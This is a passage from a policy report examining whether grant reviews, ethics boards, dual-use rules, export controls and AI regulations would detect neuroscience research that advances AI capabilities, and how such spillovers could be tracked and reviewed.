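NIH staff and an advisory council then choose among the applications that scored well. NIH's *Brain Research through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies (BRAIN) Funding Policies and Considerations* lists four factors for 2026: scientific merit, relevance to the programme, balance across the portfolio, and available funds. For portfolio balance, NIH gives special consideration to projects that fill gaps in its research, which does not require asking how much of the budget goes to research on learning rules that AI companies could use. NIH (2025) announced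 an NIH-wide strategy that adds health priorities and the needs of the scientific workforce, neither of which has much to do with AI.

Political appointees could also stop the grant. KFF Health News' *Changes at NIH Give Political Appointees Greater Power* reports that an August 2025 executive order lets them cancel grants that do not fit an agency's priorities and tells senior officials not to routinely defer to peer reviewers. But an appointee would have grounds to object to faster AI progress only if slowing it were a priority. The same administration launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to use AI to speed up research.

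The effect on AI would be easiest to see in an application under NIH's NeuroAI topic, but the applicants would present it as a strength.

### The questions NSF and the EU ask

The same team might apply to NSF, where every proposal has to describe its "broader impacts". According to NSF's *Broader Impacts*, reviewers begin with the project's potential to benefit society, and the outcomes NSF hopes for include economic competitiveness and national security. A team that expected its work to improve AI would therefore have good reason to say so. The National Science Board (2025), which oversees NSF, has proposed renaming the criterion "Societal Benefits", which would make applicants even less likely to mention a risk.

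Section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave NSF 24 months to start requiring applicants to address any ethical, social, safety or security issues before it awards funding. According to PolicyRisk's *Research ethics*, applicants can either describe foreseeable risks to society and how they would reduce them, or state that none are apparent. The university association AAU notes that NSF also has to explain what counts as a "readily foreseeable or quantifiable risk".

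It is unclear whether this requirement ever took effect. NSF (2024) was still asking the public how to carry it out in October 2024, two months after the deadline. NSF later put off a new edition of its proposal guide, the obvious place for such a rule, and kept the 2024 edition with amendments. NSF has since drafted a complete replacement, which went to a second round of public comment in the autumn (Cobb, 2026, *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG*).

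Even if the question were in force, it would probably not catch the mouse project. When the team applies, it does not know what rule it will find, if any, so it could honestly answer that no risk is apparent. The law also directs NSF to encourage grant holders to update their account of risks and benefits in their annual reports. That timing is better, because the team would have its equation by the third or fourth report. But the updates would be voluntary, and the team would still have to think of AI when describing the risks.

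NSF has a separate security check called TRUST, which began in the 2025 financial year with proposals on quantum technology. NSF planned to extend it to AI and other important technologies, according to Nextgov's *NSF releases new framework for ensuring security in scientific research* (2024). Reviewers check whether applicants have disclosed their foreign ties and other funding, whether they follow the rules, and whether the research raises foreseeable national security issues (Stony Brook University's *National Science Foundation (NSF) Research Security Guidance*). If NSF treated the mouse project as AI research, an official might well ask what the learning rule could do. But the official would mainly worry about a rival country getting the technology, and would see its adoption by an American company as a success.

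In the EU, applicants for research funding complete an ethics self-assessment, and their answers can become binding terms of the grant. *The governance of dual-use research in the EU* (Ulnicane, 2020) describes the version used in Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme from 2014 to 2020. Projects had to focus exclusively on civil applications, although military partners could take part. Applicants also had to say whether their work could produce materials, methods, technologies or knowledge that others might misuse for unethical purposes. "Knowledge" could include a learning rule, but a company that used the rule to train a chatbot more cheaply would not be misusing it in the ordinary sense. Most teams would therefore answer no.

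The current programme, Horizon Europe, adds a question about whether a project develops or uses AI. The mouse team would have to answer yes, because it uses image-recognition software to track the animals. The follow-up questions cover matters such as discrimination and human oversight of the software, so they would lead the team to examine the tracking software but not the equation the experiment produces.

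### Animal and human-subjects boards

Before the experiments start, a committee at each university must approve the treatment of the mice. The main US animal welfare statute does not cover laboratory-bred mice, but NIH funding conditions do. The committee asks whether the team needs these animals, whether it could use fewer, and how it will limit pain. European authorities also weigh the harm to the animals against the expected benefit to people, other animals or the environment, and they could count better AI as one of those benefits.

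Suppose the team also asks 40 volunteers to learn two sequences of key presses, to see whether people protect old skills in the same way. A human-subjects board then has to decide whether the risks to the volunteers are reasonable given the likely benefits and the importance of the knowledge. Under federal rules, the board should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, among those risks. A board member who realised what the equation could do for AI would therefore have to leave that out of the decision.

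The restriction makes sense because these boards know how to protect volunteers, but few of them could forecast the consequences of a scientific idea. Still, *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, by SACHRP, a federal advisory committee on human research, recommends that boards try to reduce risks to living people whom a study may expose to harm even though they are not its subjects. This might include a volunteer's family if the study used an infectious vaccine. It almost certainly would not include people affected by an AI product years later, because the harm would come from applying the knowledge and not from the study.

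The BRAIN Initiative's Neuroethics Working Group advises NIH. Its guiding principles, published in 2018, deal mostly with safety, privacy, autonomy and fairness for people whose brains researchers study or alter, though they also include paying attention to possible malign uses of neuroscience tools. An adviser could raise the effect on AI under that last principle, but the group does not approve individual grants, and nothing would prompt it to examine this one.

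### Dual-use rules and the limits of biology

Dual-use research has a good purpose, but its results could also cause serious harm. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, replaced the previous American rules on it. The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful, and for life-science research involving certain foreign countries and institutions.

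The mouse project would have to go through this check. Institutions that receive federal life-science money must evaluate all their life-science research against the policy's definitions, and lead scientists must state in writing whether a proposal meets them. A new review body can audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. An institution can lose its eligibility for federal life-science funding for up to five years over a false statement.

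The definitions, however, cover only biological agents, meaning microbes, infectious material and toxins that can cause harm. The policy lists seven outcomes of concern, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment, and a learning rule can't produce any of them. The team's methods might come closest, because neuroscientists often use disabled viruses to carry genes into neurons, for example to make active cells glow, and the list includes changing which cells or species an agent can infect. A careful team would therefore check its viruses, establish that they were harmless and answer no.

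Other parts of the text are much broader. Scientists have to consider technological, informational and "epistemic" risks as well as biological ones, and the harms that count include damage to the economy or national security. Those terms could describe the effects of advanced AI, but they apply only when a project involves a biological agent. The review body must have expertise in fields ranging from molecular biology to law enforcement. AI is not one of the required fields, although the body can add others.

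The policy does mention AI once. The White House science office will convene a group from several agencies to monitor advances where biology and AI meet, including biological research done entirely on computers. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) links this to fears that AI could help someone design a deadly pathogen. The mouse project raises the opposite concern, that biological research could advance AI. The group's mandate is broad enough to cover both, and it may be the easiest existing body to assign to the problem, but the policy does not direct it to look at individual grants.

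Agencies are still putting the policy into practice. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) promised guidance for institutions within 120 days, a deadline that passed in mid-November. More detail is unlikely to widen the policy's scope. The official summary from ASPR, the US health department's emergency preparedness office, is titled *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* and states that the policy is not meant to impede basic research or its publication. NSF's draft rules are also narrow. As Cobb points out, they replace the older and wider term "dual use research of concern" with "dangerous gain of function".

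### The Human Brain Project's opinion on dual use

The closest precedent for checking brain research for its effect on AI is "Responsible Dual-Use", an opinion that the ethics and society team of the Human Brain Project published on 21 December 2018. The project received about €400 million from the EU. The team spent several years on the opinion and consulted scientists, policy makers and members of the public.

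The EU's definition of dual use came from its export rules and covered normally civilian goods, software and technology with possible military uses. Ulnicane, who helped write the opinion and co-chaired the group that carried it out, explains that this definition worked badly for brain research. Early-stage researchers produce few "goods", so many concluded that dual use did not apply to them. The split between civilian and military was also too simple, because a laboratory may take money from civilian and military funders, and the same result may serve both.

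The opinion instead covered neuroscience and "brain inspired developments in information and communication technologies" with political, security, intelligence or military uses that could threaten people's safety or well-being. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Limits of Dual Use* had argued for the same four areas. The opinion also counted research as "of concern" if the researchers showed no responsible regard for such uses. Its examples included robots and weapons that use machine learning to select targets. The opinion therefore recognised that findings about brains could make computers more capable, which none of the American reviews of the mouse grant requires anyone to consider.

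The project's leaders approved the opinion and set up a working group of scientists, engineers and administrators from every division. According to the Danish Board of Technology Foundation's *Responsible use of brain research and super computing technologies*, the group's job included evaluating the project's own research. *Ethics and Society in Brain Research* (2023) describes workshops in which the ethics team and the scientists whose work seemed most likely to raise concerns wrote science-fiction-style scenarios together. The work also led to an online self-assessment tool, the Human Brain Project's *Dual Use of Concern and Misuse*.

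If the mouse team had belonged to the Human Brain Project, someone would probably have asked how else its equation could be used. The working group might have considered a surveillance camera that learns new faces every day without forgetting old ones, and could have recorded that use as a concern. It would have had much less to say about a company using the equation in an ordinary chatbot, because the opinion deals with harmful uses in particular areas, not general gains in AI capability. Such gains have no single user or purpose for a reviewer to object to.

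The ethics team also acknowledged that open science makes it hard to manage how people apply brain research, Research Professional News reported. The Human Brain Project existed partly to share data and computing tools, and it could not choose who used them once they were shared. In its proposals to the EU, the team called for an advisory body to oversee all EU-funded research with political, security, intelligence or military potential. In 2020 Ulnicane wrote that none of the other large brain projects, including the American one, was developing comparable arrangements.

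Two international agreements on neurotechnology exist, but neither sets up a check on what brain research contributes to AI, and neither is legally binding. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted a recommendation in 2019 that asks governments and companies to anticipate misuse of neurotechnology and to protect personal brain data. Its definition of neurotechnology includes devices and procedures that "emulate" the human nervous system, which could cover some brain-inspired computing but not a rule learned from research on mice. UNESCO's recommendation of November 2025 covers technology that measures or alters the nervous system. It treats AI mainly as something that makes such technology more powerful, for example by helping an employer infer a worker's mental state from brain signals.

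### Publication

Export controls do not cover the results that the mouse team sends to a journal. These controls restrict the sharing of sensitive technology as well as the sale of goods, and in the US they can apply even to a conversation with a foreign colleague in the same building. But American rules exempt fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, provided the team has not accepted restrictions on publication. EU rules have similar exemptions for basic scientific research and for information already in the public domain. The team's equation is exempt under both sets of rules, so nobody assesses what it could do.

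The team could lose the American exemption if a corporate sponsor had the right to block publication. Export officials would then have a reason to look at the research, but they would check it against a list of controlled technologies that probably would not include a general learning rule. The rules are therefore stricter for private work than for published work, which every AI developer can read.

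Funders push for fast and complete disclosure. The BRAIN programme requires teams to share their data, and NSF's draft rules would end the 12-month delay NSF now allows before a paper becomes free to read. The new life-science policy suggests stricter journal review only for manuscripts on potentially dangerous biological agents.

Machine learning conferences come closer to asking the right question. Suppose a theorist on the team turns the equation into an algorithm and submits it to NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences. NeurIPS introduced broader impact statements in 2020 and replaced them a year later with a checklist that includes a question about possible harm to society. Under the checklist's instructions, authors should mention a harmful use if there is a direct path to it, such as using a better image generator to produce fake photographs. However, they need not point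 out that a generic method for training neural networks, such as the theorist's algorithm, could help people train image generators faster.

ICML, another leading conference, also requires an impact statement, but it offers a standard sentence for authors who see no consequence that needs special mention. The theorist could use that sentence in good faith. The original mouse paper would go to a neuroscience journal, where probably nobody would ask for a statement about AI.

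### After a company adopts the rule

Reviewers of finished AI systems are much better placed to notice the equation's effects. The EU's AI Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, so it does not cover the theorist's demonstration program. The company's language model is a general-purpose model, meaning it can do many kinds of task, so the company has duties under the Act once the model is on the EU market.

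The company must keep technical documentation that describes the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Of all the checkpoints after publication, this is the most likely to reveal where the idea came from, because an engineer explaining the choice might cite the mouse paper. But the Act does not require a history of each method, so "It reduced the cost of updating the model" would be an acceptable reason. The documentation is also not public.

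Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations in total. Companies must test these models, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The invented equation could push a company's model over this threshold even as the company uses far less computation each year. Suppose a smaller company trains a new model from scratch four times a year, with 8 × 10²⁴ calculations each time. Every model stays below the threshold. If the company switches to the new method, it trains one model and adds updates of 0.8 × 10²⁴ each. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat later development by the same company as part of the same model, so the third update would bring the total to 10.4 × 10²⁴, just over the threshold.

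A compute threshold would catch a model trained with more efficient methods only by luck, since needing less compute more often lets a capable model stay below the threshold. The EU AI Act allows the Commission to change the threshold as algorithms improve. To do so, the Commission would need to know that methods had become more efficient, but not that the gains came from neuroscience research on mice.

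American oversight of finished models is looser. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, although Lawfare argued in October that the system works like licensing in practice. Companies made further voluntary commitments in the White House accord of September 2026, and Reuters reported in December that six of them had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Government testers could find that a model has become better at something dangerous, and auditors could check whether a company follows its own procedures. Neither the framework's early access nor these commitments depend on where a training method came from.

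Companies' own safety frameworks are also based on what a model can do. The best-known frameworks describe tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the precautions to take if a model has them. Anthropic's 2024 policy came close to measuring spillovers directly. It called for a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one tested, defined partly as a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which counts both better algorithms and more computation. If the mouse equation had made training four times as efficient, that alone could have triggered a new assessment.

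The hypothetical company might still get through these tests without anyone noticing a change. Updating its model costs less than retraining it, but the resulting model has the same knowledge and scores about the same, so a test of dangerous abilities would show nothing new. Weekly updates would create a second problem, because a test describes the model only on the day of the test. An evaluator would then need to repeat the tests or find a way to predict the effects of the updates.

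### Seeing the capability without seeing the source

| Checkpoint | Trigger | Is the spillover seen? |
|---|---|---|
| NIH peer review and funding decision | An application for NIH money | Only if someone mentions it, and then as a benefit |
| NSF broader impacts | An application for NSF money | Possibly, as a benefit |
| NSF risk statement under the 2022 law | An application, if the requirement is in force | Unlikely: the finding does not exist yet |
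| EU ethics self-assessment | An application for EU research money | Unlikely: the questions are about misuse and the project's own AI tools |
| Animal committee | Experiments on live vertebrates | No, except as a possible benefit in Europe |
| Human-subjects board | Research on volunteers | No: US rules tell the board to leave out long-range effects |
| BRAIN neuroethics advice | A question from NIH | Possible, but nothing prompts it |
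| US dual-use policy of 2026 | Life-science research at a federally funded institution | No: it covers only biological agents and foreign involvement |
| Human Brain Project working group (until 2023) | Research within that project | Partly: harmful uses, but not a general gain in capability |
| Export controls | Sharing of controlled technology | No: published fundamental research is exempt |
| Conference impact statement | A machine learning paper | Unlikely: NeurIPS does not expect it for generic training methods |
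| EU AI Act | A general-purpose model on the EU market | The capability, often; the source, only if the company volunteers it |
| US voluntary framework and accord | A leading model from a participating company | The capability, perhaps; the source, no |
| Company safety frameworks | A new or notably more capable model | Dangerous abilities, yes; lower costs, sometimes; the source, no |

Reviewers of a neuroscience project have no reason to ask about AI, and people who examine AI models can see a change without having a reason to ask whether neuroscience contributed to it. The US government could have both a mouse study's grant number and an AI company's test results on file, and no official would have a reason to compare them.

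A regulator who wants to control a particular model doesn't need to know about the grant that funded the research behind it. If the model can help someone make a weapon, its developer needs to restrict it whether the underlying method came from neuroscience, mathematics or chance.

But restricting one company's model doesn't stop other developers from using the equation, which has been in a public journal for a year or more. A funder deciding whether to pay for the next stage of the mouse research would also learn nothing from the model's test results. NIH could renew the grant because of what it revealed about memory, and fund three more like it, without learning that an AI company was the first to use the result.

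## How the flow from neuroscience to AI could be tracked

Tracking the flow would require linking records that different organisations keep separately: grants, papers, patents, researchers' employers and descriptions of AI models. Innovation researchers have already linked millions of these records, mostly to find out whether public research is worth funding. Their methods could trace some neuroscience into AI, but they work much better years later than at the time.

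### Grant texts and award databases

NIH lists its awards in a public database called RePORTER, and a commercial service called Dimensions covers many other funders. In *Funding the Frontier*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) connected 7 million grants to 140 million papers and 160 million patents. They consulted data teams at NIH and NSF. Their system also predicts which topics and researchers are likely to have a large impact, so that funders can invest in them. Someone tracking capability spillovers could search grant abstracts for phrases such as "learning rule" or "brain-inspired computing", then use the same links to follow each grant to its papers and patents.

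Grant texts give the earliest warning because they become public around the time the money is awarded. But an abstract describes what a team hopes to find. The invented mouse team would have written about memory, years before it had an equation that an AI company could use. Applicants under NIH's NeuroAI topic, however, must promise a contribution to computing, so a search would flag nearly all of them, including those who never deliver one.

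A tracker could also examine the wording of papers as soon as they are published. The *Translation Readiness Index* (2026) scores papers by how closely their language resembles that of research already linked to patents. However, this score mainly separates applied research from abstract research, and a paper about mice in a maze would probably count as abstract.

### Citations in patents and AI papers

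In *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*, Li, Azoulay and Sampat show how to link grants to inventions. They took 365,380 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2007, found the papers that acknowledged each grant, and looked for companies' patents that cited those papers. Patents directly acknowledged only 8.4% of the grants, but 31% had produced a paper that a company's patent cited. Looking only at the funded scientists' own patents would therefore have missed most of the links.

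The results also suggest that a tracker shouldn't ignore basic research. Company patents cited work from 35% of the grants aimed at a disease and 30% of the others, a small difference. These were all life-science patents, so the figures for AI could differ.

The same procedure would be harder to apply to AI because there is no agreed way to identify an AI patent. Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data*, compared four methods on US patents from 1990 to 2019. A keyword search found 67,187 AI patents, while a machine learning method from the US patent office found 595,047. Only 1.36% of the patents identified by at least one method, or about 10,000, were identified by all four. The methods also gave conflicting results on whether growth in AI patenting was speeding up or slowing down. Hötte and colleagues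 recommend using several methods, which for a tracker would mean reporting a range.

The citation data are easy to get. *Reliance on Science* (2024), a free dataset, lists patents' citations to papers through 2023 and records whether the applicant or the examiner added each one. It includes citations in a patent's body as well as on its front page. Marx and Fuegi (2020), in *Reliance on Science by Inventors*, found that studies using only the front page understate how much inventions depend on academic science. De Rassenfosse (2026) adds 265,000 references to scientific literature from the letters in which US examiners explain their decisions. These might reveal a neuroscience paper that an applicant left out, but examiners look for earlier work that resembles an invention, whether or not the inventor knew of it.

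Patent citations are poor evidence of influence because their main purpose is to mark out what the patent legally covers. Patents often omit papers the inventor used and cite papers that weren't important to the invention. *Reliance on Scientific Ideas in Patenting* (Arts and Melluso) collected patents that almost certainly used an idea from a particular paper, for example because the inventor had co-written it. Only 26% to 56% of these patents, depending on the group, cited the paper. The paper also reports surveys in which inventors said that roughly 50% to 70% of the papers cited in their patents had not been important to the invention.

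Arts and Melluso propose tracing phrases instead of citations. Their program finds the first paper to use a phrase such as "monoclonal antibody", then looks for the phrase in later patents. The ideas it traces are 46 years old on average when a patent reuses them, compared with 10 years for the papers that patents cite, so it could reveal older influences that citations miss. Because 96% of all patents contain at least one phrase that began in science, a tracker would have to narrow the search to phrases from neuroscience that appear in AI patents. It would also miss ideas that engineers renamed, as they did when Fukushima's C-cells became "pooling".

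Citations in AI papers appear sooner, since researchers often post a paper online within months of finishing the work. But they would mostly reveal classical concepts, as Duarte's analysis found. Many citations are also little more than courtesies. In a survey described by Arts and Melluso, 9,000 academics said that more than half of the papers they had cited had only a minor influence on their work. A program that analyzes the sentence around each citation could filter out some of these, but it would still depend on researchers knowing and acknowledging where their ideas came from.

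### What the Observatory counts

One public tracker already has a page on the two fields. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which monitors published research, recently added "AI + neuroscience" to its Research Almanac. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* lists the page among "applied AI subtopics", and the numbers on it fit that description:

| Authors' country or company | "AI + neuroscience" articles, 2019–2024 | Share of total |
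|---|---|---|
| India | 3,993 | 24% |
| United States | 2,868 | 17% |
| China | 2,839 | 17% |
| United Imaging Healthcare (the leading company) | 52 | 0.3% |
| DeepMind | 9 | 0.05% |

The company shares in the table are based on a total of about 16,700 articles, inferred from the country shares. The company with the most articles makes medical scanners. DeepMind, which credited neuroscience with inspiring DQN's experience replay and elastic weight consolidation, has nine articles over six years.

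According to ETO's *Documentation*, an article usually gets onto the page if one set of statistical models classifies it as being about AI and another scores neuroscience among its three best-fitting academic subjects. A paper on finding tumours in brain scans easily meets both conditions. A paper that turns the mouse equation into a training method is certainly about AI, but if it spends one paragraph on mice and the rest on language models, neuroscience may not make the top three. Even if it does, the paper adds one to the same total as the tumour paper, because the count doesn't record which field contributed to the other.

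Other counts have the same limitation. *Quantitative Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Integration in Neuroscience* (2025) drew on about 50,000 papers and searched neuroscience for AI terms, so it measures the use of AI in neuroscience.

ETO could measure the reverse flow without collecting new kinds of data. It could take AI papers that have no medical subject and count how many of their references are to neuroscience. Senden (2025) did something similar within neuroscience in *The Evolving Landscape of Neuroscience*, sorting 461,316 articles into clusters by topic and examining the citations between clusters. Adding AI papers to such a map would show which areas of brain research AI researchers draw on, and whether that changes. The results would be somewhat out of date, because the Almanac's 2026 edition stops at 2024. The Almanac also covers only articles with an English title or abstract,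 so it leaves out some Chinese research.

### Researchers who change jobs

Researchers who move from neuroscience to AI also bring ideas with them. A tracker could list everyone who has published in neuroscience, then look for the same names on later papers and patents from AI companies. Such matching is practical. ITIF's *27 percent of inventors who have earned AI patents have also published* (2020) describes a study that matched inventors to authors and found that 27% of AI patents had an inventor who had also published an AI paper, compared with less than 10% of patents in general.

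A job change appears in the data only when the person publishes or patents something in the new job. Someone who joins a company and does neither is missed, although professional networking sites might fill part of the gap. A move is also weak evidence of what knowledge the person brought. A neuroscientist hired to write software for data centres would be flagged in the same way as one hired to design learning rules. Job changes are therefore more useful for deciding whom to interview than for measuring a contribution.

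### Ablation and disclosure

Ablation can't discover a link, but it can rule out false ones. The versions with and without the brain-inspired part must be tuned equally because, as Bavaresco warned, implementation details can decide the result. The test can be quick when the developer has released the code. Outside researchers identified what drove the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's results within months of its publication. The test is much harder when the code is secret or the system is too expensive to retrain, which is usually true of the leading commercial models.

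A regulator or institute could ask an AI company to list the methods that most reduced its training costs over the past year, and any research from outside computer science that its engineers remember using. The company would answer when a model is released, or later, and its answers would depend on what its engineers remember and what it wants others to believe. Bahdanau's account of how he thought of attention became public years after the invention, and a start-up may call its product brain-inspired because investors like the phrase.

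Secrecy limits all these methods except the search of grant texts. ETO warns that companies and militaries may never write up some of their research, and that it can't tell how much it is missing. In the mouse example, outsiders could still find the equation in a public journal and see that it might be useful, but they couldn't see that a company had used it. If companies publish less about their methods, a lack of citations to neuroscience will become weaker evidence that they aren't using it.

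AI tools may make neuroscience's influence harder to trace. The Transmitter's *AI in neuroscience* describes language models as routinely used to search, summarise and combine scientific papers. An engineer could ask a model how to stop a network from forgetting, receive a version of the mouse equation, and say in good faith that no neuroscience was involved. There is no well-documented case of this, so the possibility is a reason for caution, not an explanation for the low citation counts. AI tools could also make disclosure more accurate. If a company logs the papers its AI tools open, those logs will be more reliable than an engineer's memory, although they won't show what a model learned from papers in training.

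### Why most flags would be wrong

Even a good signal produces mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that neuroscientists publish 50,000 papers a year and that 5 of them will eventually matter to AI. A flag catches 80% of those 5 and wrongly picks out 2% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that will matter | 4 | 1 | 5 |
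| All other papers | 1,000 | 48,995 | 49,995 |
| Total | 1,004 | 48,996 | 50,000 |

Only 4 of the 1,004 flags are right, or about one in 250. The general formula is

share of flags that are right = cm / [cm + f(N − m)]

Here N is the number of papers, m is the number that matter, c is the share of those that the flag catches, and f is the share of the others that it wrongly flags. Improving c barely helps, because even if the flag caught all 5 papers that matter, they would rise only from 0.4% to 0.5% of flagged papers. For half the flagged papers to matter, f would have to fall from 2% to about 0.008%.

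A second check helps more, provided it uses different information. Suppose an expert reads the 1,004 papers, keeps 80% of the ones that matter and wrongly keeps 5% of the others. About 53 papers remain, of which 3 matter. At two hours a paper, the reading would take about 2,000 hours, or roughly one person's working year. That is acceptable if a flag leads only to someone watching a paper's citations for a few years, but the initial flags would be a bad basis for delaying 1,004 research projects.

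These figures assume a reader who can recognise an important paper early, and experts may not be good at that. In *The Future of the Brain, past and present*, Mineault (2026) reviews forecasts that leading neuroscientists made in 2014 and concludes that people are very bad at predicting technology that improves exponentially. Nobody has measured how accurately an expert or a program would identify important papers early, and there are few confirmed cases to test them on.

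### Testing the signals on past cases

The three best-known examples offer a rough test. Suppose today's databases and methods had existed since the 1950s. This is what each signal would probably have picked up:

| Signal | Visual cortex | Dopamine | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant texts | Nothing: the research was about how cats see | Nothing from the recordings, but perhaps Sutton and Barto's project in the late 1970s | Nothing documented |
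| Citations in AI papers | The neocognitron, in 1980 | Citations after 1997, when the algorithm was already old | A glimpse model in 2014, but not the translation program or the transformer |
| Shared wording | "Simple" and "complex" cells, in 1980 | Prediction errors, in 1997, but the idea had come from AI | The word "attention", in 2014 |
| Job changes | Nothing: Fukushima was an engineer | Hassabis's move from neuroscience to DeepMind, before DQN | Nothing documented |
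| Ablation | Possible from 1980, to show whether the layers helped | Showed in 2015 that replay helped, though the method came from engineering | Possible from 2014, to show that attention helped but not where it came from |
| Inventors' accounts | A clear debt, in 1980 | A clear denial that dopamine research had any influence | A weak, personal link, reported years later |

Research on the visual cortex is the only clear success. Citations would have flagged it in 1980, 21 years after the first recordings in cats and 32 years before AlexNet, which is plenty of warning. But the neocognitron could barely recognize ten digits then, and nothing would have distinguished it from brain-inspired programs that led nowhere. The 1989 network built on Fukushima's work, so a tracker that followed citations back only one step might have credited him and missed the cat recordings. Li, Azoulay and Sampat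 also followed only one step, and they acknowledge that this misses some links.

Research on the visual cortex would also have raised false alarms. For example, AlexNet included a step that its inventors said was inspired by lateral inhibition, but later engineers dropped it.

The dopamine recordings would have caused a false alarm. A count of links between neuroscience and AI would have risen after 1997, even though the ideas were flowing from AI to neuroscience. To avoid this mistake, a tracker has to check whether the algorithm existed before the finding. Grant text would have been more useful than a count of links. Sutton and Barto's project was meant to assess Klopf's hypothesis about neurons, so a search of grant text for such projects could have found it more than ten years before TD-Gammon. But a tracker that covered only neuroscience would have missed animal psychology, which had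 a larger influence on reinforcement learning.

A search for shared words would have wrongly linked the transformer to neuroscience because of the term "attention", while citations would have given the right answer. But a strong citation signal does not always mean that a technology is brain-like. Von Neumann's 1945 computer design cited only McCulloch and Pitts's model of neurons, so a measure based on citations would rate the ordinary digital computer as highly brain-inspired.

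This test can't show how often the signals would be wrong, because it uses three famous cases and search terms chosen with hindsight. A fairer test would hide everything published after, say, 2005. People would agree on search rules, use them to flag neuroscience papers from before that date, and then check the later records to count how many of the flagged papers had influenced AI methods by 2025. The public citation data are good enough to try this, and it would cost little compared with most brain research grants.

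### Who could do the tracking

No single organisation can see the whole route from a grant to a product:

| Organisation | What it can see | What it can require | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funders, such as NIH and NSF | Applications and progress reports, including unpublished plans | Reports from the teams they fund | No authority over how AI companies use published results |
| AI security institutes | Some unreleased models, and developers' explanations of them | Usually only what developers have agreed to | No routine access to grant files |
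| Independent observatories, such as ETO | Published papers, patents and grants | Nothing | Company secrets stay hidden |

Funders have the strongest powers over the early stages. Since 1980, US law has required universities to tell the government about patents that result from public funding, though Li, Azoulay and Sampat suspect that some go unreported. A funder could similarly ask teams, for several years after a grant ends, whether any AI developer has contacted them or used their work. It would have to treat the answers carefully, because researchers hoping for another grant have a reason to exaggerate their influence, as does an agency that has to justify its budget.

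AI security institutes are better placed to ask companies whether they have adopted methods from neuroscience, because companies already share confidential information with them for safety tests. Most institutes could only request an answer. The EU's AI Office can demand documentation, but that documentation doesn't have to include a method's history.

Observatories have no such access, but they have less reason to exaggerate, and they can publish what they find. Other researchers need to be able to check the results, but licences prevent ETO from releasing the data behind the Almanac. An observatory that used only open sources, such as *Reliance on Science* and the OpenAlex database of papers, would avoid this problem.

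The most practical arrangement would probably divide the work. An observatory could screen the open literature once a year and have experts narrow the flagged findings to a few dozen. NIH and NSF could check those against their progress reports. A security institute could then ask developers, in confidence, whether they had used any of the remaining findings. Developers could refuse to answer, but the funder would still know which findings to ask about again.

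## Whether NeuroAI grants should be reviewed for their effect on AI capabilities

Funders can use tracking to see what became of research they have already paid for. In a capability-impact review, they would assess before or during funding whether a project is likely to advance AI capabilities, and with what consequences. Reviewers of neuroscience grants now treat such advances as a benefit, if they consider them at all. The evidence on whether a capability-impact review would work therefore comes from schemes designed for other risks.

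The grants in question fund one direction of NeuroAI, neuroscience that could improve AI. A review might also cover basic research by scientists who have no interest in AI, and much of the disagreement is about this research.

### Four options

| Option | Who decides | On what evidence | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | The usual peer reviewers and agency staff | Scientific merit and the funder's existing criteria | Nothing on account of AI |
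| One disclosure question in the application | The applicants answer, and a grant officer reads the answer | The applicants' own forecast | Advice, or a request for a fuller answer |
| Yearly review of the whole portfolio | A panel of neuroscientists, AI researchers and safety specialists advises the funder | Progress reports, papers and tracking signals for all grants together | Advice, money for safety work, changes to the next call for proposals |
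| Project review triggered by stated criteria | A similar panel recommends, and the funder decides | The full proposal or a new result, and a conversation with the team | Advice, added safety work, delayed release or refusal |

With no review, the mouse team in the earlier invented example would publish its equation for how brains protect old memories. A disclosure question on the grant application would miss the equation because the team wouldn't have discovered it yet. A yearly panel could find it in a progress report, perhaps before publication, and notice that three other grants are producing similar equations.

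Under a triggered review, a funder might send a project to the panel if the application promises to improve AI, if an AI company is a partner, or if the team produces a learning rule that works on a computer. The mouse team would meet only the last criterion, in its third or fourth year.

Some possible consequences of a review would burden a team much more than others. The funder could advise the team, perhaps by introducing it to a safety researcher. It could add safety work, for example through a small extra grant to test whether a network that resists forgetting also resists attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from it. It could delay release of the paper or code for some months while an AI security institute examined the method, but a team that accepts limits on publication could lose its exemption from US export controls. If the funder refused the grant, the team could still look for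 another funder.

### Stanford's review of AI grants

The closest working model for a capabilities review of NeuroAI grants is Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which began in 2020 with grants from the university's AI institute. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (*ESR*, 2021) designed it to cover harms to society, which human-subjects boards leave out. Applicants write a page or more on the risks their project poses and how they will change the research to reduce them. The institute first picks the proposals it wants to fund. At least two panel members from different disciplines then read each one, rate their concern from 1 to 5 and either pass the project or ask the team to respond. The institute releases no money until the review is over, but it keeps the final decision on funding.

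The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It asked for responses from the teams behind all six large projects and 10 of the 35 small ones. It eventually supported every project, although at least one panel member had wanted to veto several.

In a survey of the small projects, 58% of the researchers who responded said the review had influenced their design. The effect seemed weaker in the interviews, where only four of 16 interviewees could name a specific change they had made. One had refocused the project's main research question on privacy. Some researchers had chosen this grant programme because it included the review, so other scientists might be less receptive.

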